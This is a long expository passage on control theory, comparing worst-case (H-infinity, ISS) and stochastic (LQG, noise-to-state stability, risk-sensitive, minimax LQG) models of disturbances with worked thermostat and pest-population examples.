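The strategy w = (P/γ²)x requires the opponent to see the state. In the version with a noisy sensor, the opponent sees it exactly, while the controller has only y. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because the controller follows a fixed rule with no randomness. An opponent who knows the rule and the starting state can work out the whole path in advance and write the pushes down as a schedule, without watching the plant. For games of fixed length, Bernhard gives the theorem that whenever the Riccati equation has a solution, the feedback controller and this schedule form a *saddle point*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

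The controller can't make the same exchange. If both players must commit to schedules, a saddle point exists only if a different Riccati equation has a solution. For the example, that equation is 1 − 2P + P²/γ² = 0, which has no −P² term. In games of unlimited length it has a solution only if γ is at least 1, the worst-case gain with no control. So a heater on a timer can't reduce the worst-case gain, and feedback accounts for the whole reduction from 1 to 0.707.

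Bernhard reports a result by Evangelos Mageirou that in a game of unlimited length the opponent's rule may fail to be an equilibrium strategy, as happens in the example when γ is below 0.732. Suppose γ is 0.707, the opponent commits to w = 2x, and the controller is switched off. The state then grows as x' = x. At each moment the opponent gains x² and loses 0.5 × (2x)², or 2x², so the score falls without limit. The rule is a best reply to u = −x, but an opponent who followed it whatever the controller did could lose badly. The controller's guarantee is unaffected, since it needs only the half of the saddle-point condition that limits what the opponent can gain.

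Control engineers also disagree over how to limit the disturbance's energy. An opponent with a fixed total can save it for the most damaging moment. In *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II*, Mannini and Rawlings (2026) object that real disturbances don't respond to what has already happened or coordinate to use up a fixed total. They prefer a separate limit at each time step, which also suits a disturbance that never stops and so has unlimited total energy. The opponent in their version is still adversarial within each step, and the best controller is no longer linear.

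The last assumption is that the two players have exactly opposite aims. The opponent gains whatever cost the controller incurs, including the cost of the controller's own effort. A neighbour who wants the room cold but doesn't care about the heating bill would choose different disturbances. The guarantee would still hold, but it would probably overstate the damage.

### Who moves first

Suppose the heater and the weather each act once. The room starts x degrees off target. The heater changes its temperature by u, and the weather, as the opponent, changes it by w, which can be at most 1 in either direction. The room ends x + u + w degrees off target, and the penalty is u² + (x + u + w)². Let the room start on target, so x = 0.

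If the controller moves first, the opponent can push in the same direction as any heating or cooling, so the controller's best choice is to do nothing. The opponent then pushes by 1, and the cost is 1. If the opponent moves first and pushes by −1, the controller replies with u = 0.5 and the cost is 0.5. The first value is the *min-max* and the second is the *max-min*. Moving second is an advantage in this game, and the min-max is never smaller than the max-min.

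Mannini and colleagues found a larger difference in a steady-state problem with two states, where the cost was 1.31 when the controller went first and 0.48 when the disturbance went first. In robust control the controller goes first, because it must commit to a rule before the disturbance is known. Putting the disturbance first describes a controller that measures the disturbance and compensates for it directly.

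In the continuous-time game, it doesn't matter which player chooses first at any given instant. The running score contains no product of u and w, so each player's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does at that instant. The one-step game does contain such a product, because squaring x + u + w gives a term 2uw. The opponent there also faces a limit but no energy penalty, so it always pushes as hard as possible in one direction or the other, and the controller can't prepare for both at once.

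### Near the target and far from it

The standard H-infinity controller is designed for a system that starts at the target, and its gain is the same in every state. Mannini and colleagues solved the problem for any starting state, over a finite number of steps, with a limit on the disturbance's total energy. They found that the best controller changes with the distance from the target.

The one-step game shows why. The opponent pushes the room 1 further from the target than the controller's action would leave it, so the controller minimizes u² + (|x + u| + 1)². When x is between −1 and 1, the best action is u = −x, which would bring the room exactly to the target without the opponent's push. When x is above 1, the best action is u = −(x + 1)/2, which corrects 62.5 per cent of the error at x = 4 and 50.5 per cent at x = 100. With no disturbance, the best action would be u = −x/2. This is the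 *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), which is LQG control with the state visible and no noise.

Close to the target, most of the cost comes from the opponent's push. Far away, most of it comes from the starting error, and the controller has little reason to spend effort countering a push of at most 1. The advantage of moving second, which is the difference between the min-max and the max-min, is (1 − |x|)²/2 inside the near region and zero outside it.

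Mannini and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for linear plants in general. In a region around the target, the best controller is the linear H-infinity one. Outside that region, the best controller is nonlinear and approaches the LQR as the starting error grows relative to the disturbance limit. The order of moves matters only inside the region.

For the plant x⁺ = x + u + w, where x⁺ is the state one step later, with two steps and an energy limit of 1, the near region extends 1.73 on either side of the target. For another plant, the gain is 0.4 at the target and falls to 0.1 far away, so the near region is a single point and the H-infinity controller is optimal only when the room is exactly on target. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-B* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) shows that some plants, which it calls degenerate, also behave differently over long horizons. For ordinary plants,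 the best controller settles to a steady solution as the number of steps grows, and at the target this solution is standard H-infinity control. For degenerate plants, the best controller does not settle to that solution when the state starts close to the target.

Mannini and colleagues compared the nonlinear controller with standard H-infinity control in simulations of 12,000 steps. They used the worst disturbance outside the near region and random disturbances inside it, where many are equally bad. In one plant, the nonlinear controller cut the cost by 8 per cent, but only until the state entered the near region, where the two controllers are identical. In another, the disturbances kept pushing the state back out, and an 8 per cent reduction lasted throughout.

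The controller also has to track how much of its energy budget the disturbance has left, which Mannini and Rawlings treat as an extra state. After each step, the controller subtracts the energy the disturbance just used and solves a one-variable optimization to find the next gain. Once the budget is gone, the controller is exactly the LQR. For plants with 300 states, the calculation took about ten seconds per step.

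This refinement makes the controller optimal against the opponent, but not necessarily better against ordinary disturbances. Rawlings and Mannini compared a controller of this family with the LQR in simulations of a car suspension and a chemical reactor. The disturbances included road bumps, ramps and sudden changes in the feed. The LQR performed better in 70 per cent of the cases for each plant.

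## What counts as converging under each model

Average cost and worst-case gain measure how well a controller performs. Flint's definition of an optimizing system is a yes-or-no test of whether the system reaches its target and stays near it while disturbances continue. Control theorists define this kind of convergence separately for bounded disturbances and for random noise, and a system can meet one definition and fail the other.

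### Input-to-state stability

For bounded disturbances, the standard definition is *input-to-state stability*, or ISS. It extends the two-part bound for the thermostat to nonlinear systems. A system is ISS if every path satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |w|)

Here sup |w| is the largest size the disturbance has reached so far. The function β gives the effect of the starting error, which fades to zero with time. The function γ gives the lasting effect of the disturbance, which is zero when there is no disturbance and increases with the disturbance's size. (In H-infinity control, γ is a single number.) For the thermostat, β is e^(−(1+k)t)|x(0)| and γ(D) is D/(1 + k).

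In a nonlinear system, γ can be a curve. The plant x' = −x³ + w pulls its state toward zero weakly when the state is near zero and strongly when it is far away. Under a constant disturbance D, the state settles where x³ = D, so γ(D) is the cube root of D. A disturbance of 0.001 moves the state by 0.1, but a disturbance of 1,000 moves it by only 10.

The definition requires only that β and γ exist, however large they are. Sontag calls this a "topological" point of view, as opposed to a "metric" one. The plant x' = −arctan(x) + w does not meet the definition, since a constant disturbance of 1.6 makes x grow without bound. It meets a weaker condition, *integral ISS*, in which the bound depends on how much disturbance has accumulated over time, so a disturbance of 1.6 that eventually stops can move x only a limited distance.

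Engineers usually prove ISS with a *Lyapunov function* V(x), a kind of energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and unbounded far away. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved that a system is ISS exactly when some V satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −a(|x|) + c(|w|)

where a and c start at zero and increase without limit. For the cubic plant, Ito and Nishimura, in *Stability Criteria for Cascaded Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, use V = x² and obtain

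dV/dt ≤ −1.5V² + 1.5|w|^(4/3)

So V falls whenever |x| is above the cube root of |w|, which is the point where the pull and the push balance.

### ISS and the worst-case game

The H-infinity guarantee limits a total cost by the disturbance's energy, while ISS limits the distance from the target at each moment. Grüne, Sontag and Wirth, in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, proved in 1999 that the two are the same up to a change of units. If a system is ISS, one can relabel its states as y and its disturbances as v so that

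∫ y² dt ≤ y(0)² + ∫ v² dt

This means that the worst-case gain in the new units is at most 1.

The new units can be very distorted. Without a disturbance, the cubic plant takes 49.5 units of time to go from 1 to 0.1. One relabelling is y = e^((1 − 1/x²)/2) for x between 0 and 1, y = x for larger x, and the mirror image for negative x. With it, y falls at least as fast as e^(−t) from any start, but a state of 0.1 becomes 3 × 10⁻²². An engineer can learn almost nothing about degrees of temperature from a gain of 1 in such units. Grüne and colleagues see no practical use for the result, because finding the relabelling is no easier than proving stability with a Lyapunov function.

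Their proof deforms the surfaces on which V is constant into spheres. In 1999 topologists could not show that this can always be done smoothly when the state has four or five dimensions. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture later settled the four-dimensional case. The five-dimensional case was still open in May 2025, as far as Jongeneel knew when revising *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability* (2024).

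Krstic and Li (1998), in *Inverse optimal design of input-to-state stabilizing nonlinear controllers*, proved a second link, this time for controllers. Some controller can make a system ISS exactly when the equation for a certain game between control and disturbance, a more general version of the H-infinity game, has a solution. Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, designing a stable controller first and then finding the cost it minimizes. For instance, the thermostat rule u = −kx is the best play against a worst-case opponent when γ is 1 and the cost is 2kx² + u². The gain k = 4, whose cost was too high under x² + u², is therefore optimal when squared error is weighted eight times as heavily as squared effort.

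### Why ISS gives no information under white noise

With k = 1, the thermostat follows x' = −2x + w. In the example that introduced white noise, w consists of 100 random kicks of 0.1 degrees per unit of time. If each kick lasts 0.01 units of time, w is always 10 or −10, and the ISS bound on the lasting error is 5 degrees. A closer approximation to white noise has 10,000 kicks of 0.01 degrees per unit of time, so w is 100 or −100 and the bound is 50 degrees. In the limit, sup |w| and the bound are both infinite. But the standard deviation of the temperature stays at about 0.5 degrees.

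An opponent could reach the 5-degree bound by making the first set of kicks all go the same way, but random kicks almost never reach it.

### Noise-to-state stability

In the stochastic version of the definition, the noise's strength replaces its largest value. The usual notation for a noisy thermostat is

dx = −2x dt + σ dW

where W is the running total of white noise of unit intensity and σ sets its strength. Deng, Krstic and Williams (2001), in *Stabilization of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Driven by Noise of Unknown Covariance*, bounded an average of some function of the state by a function of the largest covariance, which is σ² when there is one noise source. Later papers usually state the property, *noise-to-state stability* or NSS, in terms of probability. For every small ε there must be functions β and γ such that, at each time t,

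|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup σ²)

with probability at least 1 − ε. For the thermostat, once the starting error has faded, the state is within 0.98σ of the target with probability 95 per cent and within 1.65σ with probability 99.9 per cent.

NSS combines the two disturbance models. The kicks are random, but their strength can change over time in any way, and the guarantee must hold for every pattern of change. It is as if a neighbour could choose how gusty the air in the room is, but not whether each gust is warm or cold. Deng and colleagues make this explicit with a game in which the controller's opponent chooses the covariance and is penalized for it, much as the H-infinity opponent is penalized for energy. Earlier stochastic games kept the noise fixed and gave the opponent a separate, non-random disturbance.

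If the noise vanishes at the target, a controller that doesn't know the noise strength can still bring the state to the target by estimating the strength while running. Deng and colleagues simulated this for a plant with one state. A fixed controller left a residual error, while the adaptive one removed it, even though its estimate settled at about 2.5 and the true value was 4.

A third definition, *stochastic ISS*, covers systems that face a bounded disturbance and random noise together. Tsinias (1999), in *The concept of `exponential input to state stability' for stochastic systems*, introduced an early version in which the noise has a known intensity and the bound depends only on the bounded disturbance.

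| Guarantee | What an opponent may choose | What is random | What the lasting error depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | The whole disturbance | Nothing | Its largest size |
| NSS | The strength of the noise over time | Each kick, given its strength | The largest covariance |
| Stochastic ISS | A bounded disturbance | Noise that usually vanishes at the target | The largest size of the bounded disturbance |

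### The extra term in the Lyapunov condition

Noise changes the test that a Lyapunov function must pass. A kick of size ε changes V by approximately

(dV/dx) ε + ½ (d²V/dx²) ε²

As in the LQG calculation, the first term averages to zero and the second does not. For a plant dx = f(x) dt + g(x)σ dW, the average rate of change of V, written LV, is therefore

LV = (dV/dx) f(x) + ½ (d²V/dx²) g(x)² σ²

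A system is NSS if some V satisfies LV ≤ −a(V) + c(σ²), where a and c start at zero and increase, and a has no upper limit. With V = x², the thermostat has LV = −4V + σ², which meets the condition.

Deng and colleagues describe the second-derivative term as the main obstacle to proving stochastic stability since the 1960s. It causes no trouble in LQG control because the second derivative of a quadratic V is constant, so the best LQG controller doesn't depend on the noise. They call this independence an "anomaly" of linear systems, and argue that it kept researchers from noticing the weakness of quadratic Lyapunov functions for decades. Their own designs use fourth powers, whose second derivative is zero at the target.

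### At each time, or for all time

NSS bounds the state at each time separately. The thermostat with σ = 1 is within 0.98 degrees of its target 95 per cent of the time, so over 1,000 units of time it spends about 50 outside that range. Because the kicks never stop, some run of them will eventually carry the state past any given distance from the target, although the average wait grows very quickly with the distance.

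Descriptions of NSS sometimes leave unclear whether paths must stay near the target. Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2025) write in the introduction to *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* that paths enter a neighbourhood of the target and remain in it with high probability. Their formal definition is the one above, which allows every path to leave repeatedly.

A bound for all time is possible if the noise vanishes at the target. The target is *stable in probability* if the chance of *ever* straying beyond a given distance from it can be made as small as one likes by starting close enough. If every path also converges to the target with probability 1, the target is *globally asymptotically stable in probability*. Both definitions describe a path's whole future, whereas NSS describes one moment at a time.

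### One plant, three verdicts

Consider a pest population of size x that a farmer wants to keep at zero. On average it shrinks at rate 1, but the weather changes its growth rate by d:

x' = −x + d x

If there are no pests, none appear, whatever the weather.

Suppose first that d is white noise of strength 2, which gives dx = −x dt + 2x dW. Random changes in growth shrink a typical population even when they average to zero, because a 20 per cent rise followed by a 20 per cent fall leaves 96 per cent. Here this effect adds 2 to the rate of decline, and

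x(t) = x(0) e^(−3t + 2W(t))

Since W(t) grows only about as fast as the square root of t, the −3t term dominates and the population converges to zero with probability 1.

The average of x², however, grows as e^(2t), because with V = x² the leak contributes −2x² to LV and the noise contributes 4x². The LQG cost, which averages squared errors, is therefore infinite for this plant.

In the third case, an opponent can choose any d up to 2. If the opponent keeps d at 2, then x' = x and the population grows as e^t, so the plant is not ISS. Sontag notes that plants of this type, in which the disturbance multiplies the state, are integral ISS but in general not ISS.

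| Time | Median x, random d | Average x, random d | Average x², random d | x with d = 2 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.007 | 22,000 | 148 |

Extremely rare paths produce the large average in the bottom row. At time 5, only about one path in 2,500 is above its starting value. Most of the 22,000 comes from paths that have grown more than a billionfold, and fewer than one path in 10¹⁵ grows that much. A simulation of a million runs would usually give an average below 10, so an experimenter could easily miss the second verdict.

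The third verdict depends on the push lasting. The size of d does not explain it, since white noise has no largest value. If d = 100 sin(50t), the push reaches 100 but soon reverses, and the population never exceeds 55 times its starting size and dies out.

An opponent who can change only the strength of the noise also fails to keep the pests alive. With V = |x|, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the target, so the noise adds nothing to LV. The average population is then at most e^(−t) times its starting value, however the opponent varies the strength, so |x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x(0)|/ε with probability at least 1 − ε. This has the form of the NSS bound without the noise term. An opponent who can also choose the sign of d can make the population explode.

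For noise of strength 2, the average of |x|^p changes at the rate p(2p − 3), so it falls for p below 1.5 and grows for p above 1.5. At p = 1.5 the average stays constant, which implies that the chance of the population ever exceeding b times its starting size is b^(−1.5). That is 3 per cent for b = 10 and 0.1 per cent for b = 100.

All these figures assume that each kick is proportional to the population just before it. If the noise instead represents weather that changes smoothly but very fast, the typical population shrinks as e^(−t) and the average of x² grows as e^(6t), but the three conclusions stay the same.

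### Guarantees that hold only for weak noise

Cui and colleagues define *small-covariance NSS* for systems that hold their target when the noise is weak but lose it when the noise is strong. It requires the same bound as NSS, but only while σ² stays below some threshold. The Lyapunov condition is also looser, since a(V), the rate at which V falls without noise, may level off at a finite limit.

A simple example is

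dx = −x/(1 + x²) dt + σ dW

which describes a ball in a valley whose sides flatten out. With V = x², LV = −2V/(1 + V) + σ². The first term never goes below −2, so the threshold is σ² = 2. Below it, the state settles into a stable spread. The distance that contains the state 95 per cent of the time is 0.48 for σ² = 0.1, 12.7 for σ² = 1 and about 4,500 for σ² = 1.5. At σ² = 2 or more there is no stable spread, and the state wanders ever further away.

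The example also exposes a gap in Cui and colleagues' proof of their general theorem. In one step, they claim that the average of V always stays below a fixed limit. But at σ² = 1, the average of x² grows without limit, even though the state has a stable spread. The step is sound when V falls in proportion to its own size, as it does for the thermostat, and Deng and colleagues had already proved that case. When a(V) levels off, the theorem needs a different proof.

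The main application is gradient descent, a way of minimizing a function by repeatedly moving downhill, when random errors disturb each move. The result depends on how steep the function is far from its minimum. Provided that the slope doesn't change too abruptly, there are three cases:

- If the slope is at least some increasing, unlimited function of the height above the minimum, the process is NSS.
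- If that function increases but levels off, the process is small-covariance NSS. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, is an example when no boundary separates the two outcomes perfectly.
- If the slope is merely never zero except at the minimum, the process is integral NSS, in which the bound depends on the accumulated noise.

Flint's square-root program performs gradient descent, but the function it minimizes has two minima with a hump between them, so it falls outside all three cases.

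### How much error a noisy system tolerates

Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2026) show in *On robustness, input-to-state stability and backstepping for stochastic differential equations* that a system converging under random noise still converges when its equations are slightly wrong, if the original system has a suitable Lyapunov function. There is then a margin, positive everywhere except at the target, and any error within it leaves the target globally asymptotically stable in probability. The error may depend on time and on the state, so an opponent could choose it, as in the worst-case model.

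That margin may shrink very quickly near the target. But if the average of |x|^p falls exponentially for some p above 1, and the equations are smooth enough, the margin is at least proportional to the distance from the target. The pest plant meets this condition because its average of |x|^p falls for every p below 1.5. If a steady d of 2 is added to the noise, its typical population still shrinks as e^(−t), although its average population grows as e^t. Without the noise, the same d would make the population grow without limit. Unlike the three verdicts, this stabilizing effect of the noise depends on treating each kick as proportional to the population just before it.

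Errors that persist at the target require stronger conditions. Moldenhauer and colleagues prove an exponential form of stochastic ISS if the average of |x|^p falls exponentially for some p of at least 2. The pest plant doesn't meet this condition. Suppose pests also arrive from a neighbouring field at a constant rate of 1. The average population settles at 1, but the average of x² grows without limit. A bound in probability still holds, since in the long run the population is below 2.8 with probability 95 per cent. For plants that are asymptotically stable in probability but don't converge exponentially, their theorem guarantees stochastic ISS only after rescaling the disturbance by a factor that depends on the state.

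These results assume a Lyapunov function that has two continuous derivatives everywhere except perhaps at the target. Moldenhauer and colleagues exclude the target because some stable plants have no Lyapunov function that is smooth there. In the pest plant, the functions used to prove convergence, such as √|x|, have no second derivative at zero. For systems without noise, a theorem guarantees that a smooth Lyapunov function exists whenever the target is globally asymptotically stable. Moldenhauer and colleagues know of no such theorem for global asymptotic stability in probability and treat the question as open.

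Noise also breaks a rule that engineers rely on to build large systems from smaller ones. Sontag explains that, without noise, if one ISS system disturbs another, the pair is ISS too. The proof rescales the two Lyapunov functions so that the decay of the first outweighs its effect on the second. When V falls along every path, so does any increasing function of V. Under noise, rescaling adds another second-derivative term, which can reverse the result. In the pest plant, √|x| falls on average, but its fourth power, x², grows. Ito and Nishimura show that noise can therefore prevent the rescaling used in the noise-free proof, and they derive extra conditions under which a chain is stable. Moldenhauer and colleagues point to a counterexample in which a system that is asymptotically stable in probability drives one that is stochastically ISS, but the pair is not asymptotically stable in probability.

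## Risk-sensitive control and worst cases over probability distributions

LQG control and H-infinity control are two settings of one design with a single adjustable number. The design keeps the random model of disturbances and changes what the controller minimizes. Eight years before Zames posed the H-infinity problem, Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, replaced the average cost with the average of an exponential of the cost. Engineers call this *risk-sensitive control*. If C is the total cost of a run, the controller minimizes

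(2/θ) log E[exp(θC/2)]

where E is the average over the noise and θ is the adjustable number. The logarithm turns the result back into units of cost. The exponential gives expensive runs extra weight. Suppose one night in ten costs 2, because of a storm, and the other nights cost nothing. The average cost is 0.2, but with θ = 2 the criterion is 0.49.

When θ is small, the criterion is close to the average cost plus θ/4 times the variance of the cost. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026) derive this approximation in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, using a θ half as large as the one here. As θ goes to zero, the variance term disappears, leaving the average cost that LQG control minimizes.

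For the thermostat with white noise of unit intensity, the best controller is u = −Px, where P solves

1 − 2P − P² + θP² = 0

This is the Riccati equation of the H-infinity game with θ in place of 1/γ². The best gain is 0.414 at θ = 0, 0.5 at θ = 1 and 1 at θ = 2. *On the Solvability of Risk-Sensitive Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games* (2014), a paper on games with very many players, notes the same substitution for plants with one state.

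If the noise has intensity s instead of 1, θs replaces θ in the equation. At θ = 1, doubling the noise intensity raises the best gain from 0.5 to 1. Under LQG control, the best gain doesn't depend on the noise. Jacobson pointed out this difference, which means certainty equivalence fails.

θ can also be negative. The controller then discounts expensive runs, and Jacobson showed that it acts as if the disturbance were cooperating with it. At θ = −1 the thermostat's gain falls to 0.366. Kataoka and colleagues suggest exploration and some financial decisions as uses for this risk-seeking behaviour. They also show that risk-sensitive control of a nonlinear plant is equivalent to a problem in statistics. The controller makes the probabilities of the plant's paths as close as it can to a reference law under which cheap paths are exponentially more likely than expensive ones. θ determines which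 measure of closeness to use. The result requires the control and the noise to enter the plant through the same channels.

### Where the exponential average becomes infinite

The equation for P has no real solution when θ is above 2. Larger costs are less likely, but above this value exp(θC/2) grows faster than their probability shrinks, so its average is infinite once the run is long enough. At θ = 2.78, which corresponds to γ = 0.6, the average becomes infinite under every controller after 2.74 units of time, the same time at which the opponent's score in the H-infinity game becomes unlimited. Peter Whittle, a mathematician who extended the theory to noisy sensors, called this "neurotic breakdown" because the criterion is then so pessimistic that no controller does better than any other. With the noisy sensor of the earlier examples, breakdown begins at θ = 1.87 instead of 2.

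Each fixed gain k has its own breakdown point, (1 + k)²/(1 + k²), which is 1 divided by the square of its worst-case gain. The breakdown point is 1 with no control (k = 0), 1.71 at the LQG gain, 2 at k = 1, and 1.47 at k = 4. The H-infinity controller, k = 1, has the highest breakdown point.

The gain k = 1 gives a higher average cost than the LQG gain and a slightly higher variance, 0.25 per unit of time against 0.243. Its only advantage is that extremely high costs are less likely. In a long run, the chance that the total cost exceeds some very high level z falls roughly as e^(−z) at k = 1 and as e^(−0.85z) at the LQG gain. The approximation by average and variance is therefore a poor guide when θ is near 2.

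Many controllers usually keep the worst-case gain below a given γ, and risk-sensitive control also gives a way to choose among them. For the thermostat with γ = 1, every positive k keeps the gain below 1. *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988) describes the whole set for a general linear plant. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, then showed that the controller in this set that maximizes a certain entropy integral is the risk-sensitive optimal controller in the steady state. For the thermostat, this controller has k = 0.5.

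### The duality formula

A controller that trusts its noise model and dislikes large costs thus ends up behaving like one that faces an opponent. The reason is a formula from probability theory that Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, proves in a few lines. It uses the *relative entropy* R(ν‖μ) of one probability law ν with respect to another, μ. This is the average, under ν, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that ν and μ give to what happens. It is zero if the two laws are the same and positive otherwise. For any quantity J with a finite exponential average,

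log E_μ[exp(J)] = max over ν of { E_ν[J] − R(ν‖μ) }

The left side is an exponential average under the nominal law μ. The right side is the plain average of J under the law an opponent would pick if it could pick any law but incurred a penalty for departing from μ.

The proof starts from the law ν₀ whose probabilities are those of μ multiplied by exp(J) and rescaled to add up to 1. Substituting ν₀ into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every ν,

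E_ν[J] − R(ν‖μ) = log E_μ[exp(J)] − R(ν‖ν₀)

Since relative entropy is never negative, the right side is largest when ν = ν₀.

In the storm example, with θ = 2, the opponent raises the chance of a storm from 10 to 45 per cent. The average cost becomes 0.90 and the charge for the departure is 0.41. The difference, 0.49, equals the exponential average. Raising the chance further would add more to the charge than to the average cost.

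Applied to a whole run with J = θC/2, the formula becomes

(2/θ) log E[exp(θC/2)] = max over ν of { E_ν[C] − (2/θ) R(ν‖μ) }

In continuous time, an opponent who wants to keep the relative entropy finite can change the law of white noise only by adding a disturbance w, which may depend on the past. For noise of unit intensity, Ugrinovskii and Petersen (2005), in *Minimax LQG Control for Uncertain Systems*, give the relative entropy of this change as half the average energy of w. The opponent's penalty is therefore 1/θ per unit of energy, which is the penalty γ² in the H-infinity game.

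At θ = 1, as in the game with γ = 1, the opponent's best push is w = 0.5x, which cancels the controller's pull and leaves dx = −x dt + dW. The average cost is then 0.625 per unit of time. Subtracting the opponent's penalty of 0.125 for the push gives 0.5, which equals P. If the noise instead follows the nominal law, the same controller has an average cost of 0.417 per unit of time.

### How noise pushes a state out of its region

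The charge for relative entropy also determines how long random noise takes to do what an opponent does at once. Suppose a heater breaks if the room gets more than 1 degree from its target. With no controller and noise of intensity ε, the room follows

dx = −x dt + √ε dW

Without any noise, an opponent can force the state from 0 to 1 with a push of energy 2, and no less energy is enough. The lowest-energy push is w = 2x, applied to a tiny starting error. The state then moves away from the target along the reverse of the path it would have taken back.

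Noise of intensity ε can produce this push only by chance. The relative entropy of the system with the push, measured against the system with noise alone, is the push's energy divided by 2ε, which here is 1/ε. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell proved in general that, for weak noise, the mean time to escape a region grows exponentially with the least relative entropy needed to escape. In this example it grows like e^(1/ε).

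| Noise intensity ε | e^(1/ε) | Mean time to leave, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 6,500 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99 million |

The exact time in the last column differs from e^(1/ε) by a factor of about √(πε)/2, which changes slowly. Halving the noise roughly squares this time, but an opponent still needs energy 2.

Switching on the LQG controller also helps much more against random draughts than against a determined neighbour. At ε = 0.1, it lengthens the mean wait 37-fold, from 6,500 to about 240,000 units of time, but the neighbour needs only 41 per cent more energy.

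Limiting the size of the push gives a third answer. If the size of w never exceeds a limit D below 1, an uncontrolled room that starts on target never leaves the region. If D = 1.1, a steady push of that size takes the room out of the region in 2.4 units of time.

The random and worst-case models are ends of one scale only in a limited sense. The scale from θ = 0 to θ = 2 leads to an opponent who is penalized for energy, not one whose pushes have a size limit. The scale also depends on the nominal law, because an opponent penalized for relative entropy can make rare events common but can't make impossible events happen. If the nominal noise never exceeded 0.9, for example, no law with finite relative entropy to it would take the room out of its allowed range.

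### Minimax LQG

Petersen and others have used the duality formula to design controllers that are robust to uncertainty about the probability law of the noise. The engineer first states how far the true law may be from the nominal one. The laws within that distance form the *ambiguity set*, and the controller minimizes the average cost under the worst law in the set.

Petersen's simplest example has no plant, only a Gaussian random variable η with mean 0 and variance 1. The cost is η²/2, which averages 0.5. If an opponent may choose any distribution within a relative entropy of 0.5 from the original, the average cost can reach 1.573, which happens when the mean stays at 0 and the variance rises to 3.15. If the opponent may only shift the mean, the same limit allows shifts of up to 1, and the average cost reaches only 1. So a guarantee for the whole ambiguity set is more pessimistic than necessary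 if a shifted mean is the only real danger.

For a plant with feedback, Petersen limits the relative entropy to at most a constant plus half the average of the summed squares of a chosen signal z, so the limit depends on what the controller does. If z is proportional to the control action, larger control actions allow larger changes in the noise distribution. This covers the actuator error in Doyle's counterexample.

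To solve the problem, the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of τ per unit of relative entropy. Each τ gives a risk-sensitive problem with θ = 1/τ and an extra cost on z, and a search over one number finds the best τ. The solution also works with a noisy sensor. Petersen writes that an earlier method, which limited the disturbance's energy instead of its relative entropy, gave an exactly optimal controller only when the controller could measure the whole state. With a noisy sensor, it could only bound the cost.

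Petersen tested the design on a two-state plant that, like Doyle's, is unstable without control. The actuator's strength could be anywhere from half to one and a half times its modeled value. The standard LQG controller performed slightly better when the model was exactly right, but the minimax controller performed much better over the whole range of actuator strengths. Actuator strength was the only uncertain parameter, and Petersen reports no test against disturbances other than the noise and this error.

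Ugrinovskii and Petersen describe the aim as combining the performance of LQG controllers with the robustness of H-infinity controllers. The method does not help the designer choose the ambiguity set, and they add that the result depends on how well this set represents the uncertainty in the physical system.

### Laws that are hard to tell apart

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a way to choose the size of the set. They consider households and central banks whose models of the economy fit the data reasonably well but may be wrong. These decision makers need not guard against a law they could already have rejected using the data, so the set should contain only laws that are hard to distinguish from the nominal one. Hansen's page *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation* describes a decision maker who surrounds a model with alternatives that are close to it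 in relative entropy (the expected log likelihood ratio).

That quantity measures how fast the evidence builds up. If the noise follows the opponent's law, each unit of relative entropy typically multiplies the odds in favour of that law by e, so an observer needs about 4.6 units to reach odds of 100 to 1. For the thermostat, the time this takes depends on θ.

| θ | Best gain | Opponent's push | Time for the evidence to reach 100 to 1 |
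|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.04x | 14,400 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.22x | 450 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5x | 74 |
| 1.5 | 0.586 | 0.88x | 17 |
| 1.9 | 0.760 | 1.44x | 2.8 |

An engineer whose record shows no sign of an opponent over 450 units of time could rule out the opponents in the lower three rows, and would choose a θ of about 0.5. The time needed to detect the opponent goes to zero as θ approaches 2, so the H-infinity controller guards against a disturbance law that would be detected almost immediately.

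This argument needs a record taken while the controller was running, because the opponent's push depends on the state that the controller produces. Records of earlier draughts can't rule out such a push.

A fixed limit on relative entropy leads to the same calculation. *A Distributionally Robust Optimal Control Approach for Differentially Private Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves that minimizing the average cost under the worst probability distribution within the limit reduces to risk-sensitive control, with θ equal to 1 divided by the charge. For the thermostat, a limit of 0.0625 per unit of time gives θ = 1.

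Disliking risk and distrusting the model lead to the same controller, so its behaviour can't show which motive the designer had. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture on a 1999 paper by Hansen, Sargent and a co-author, treats robustness and risk-sensitivity as two interpretations of the same decision rules. Its example is a consumer who fears that a model of future income is wrong. It adds that the quantities the lecture's model predicts don't reveal this fear, since an ordinary consumer could save and spend in the same way.

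### Wasserstein balls

Relative entropy works badly when the nominal law is a list of measurements. Suppose an engineer has recorded 50 draughts and treats each as equally likely. Any law that allows a draught not on the list is infinitely far away in relative entropy, so the opponent can only change how often the 50 recorded draughts occur.

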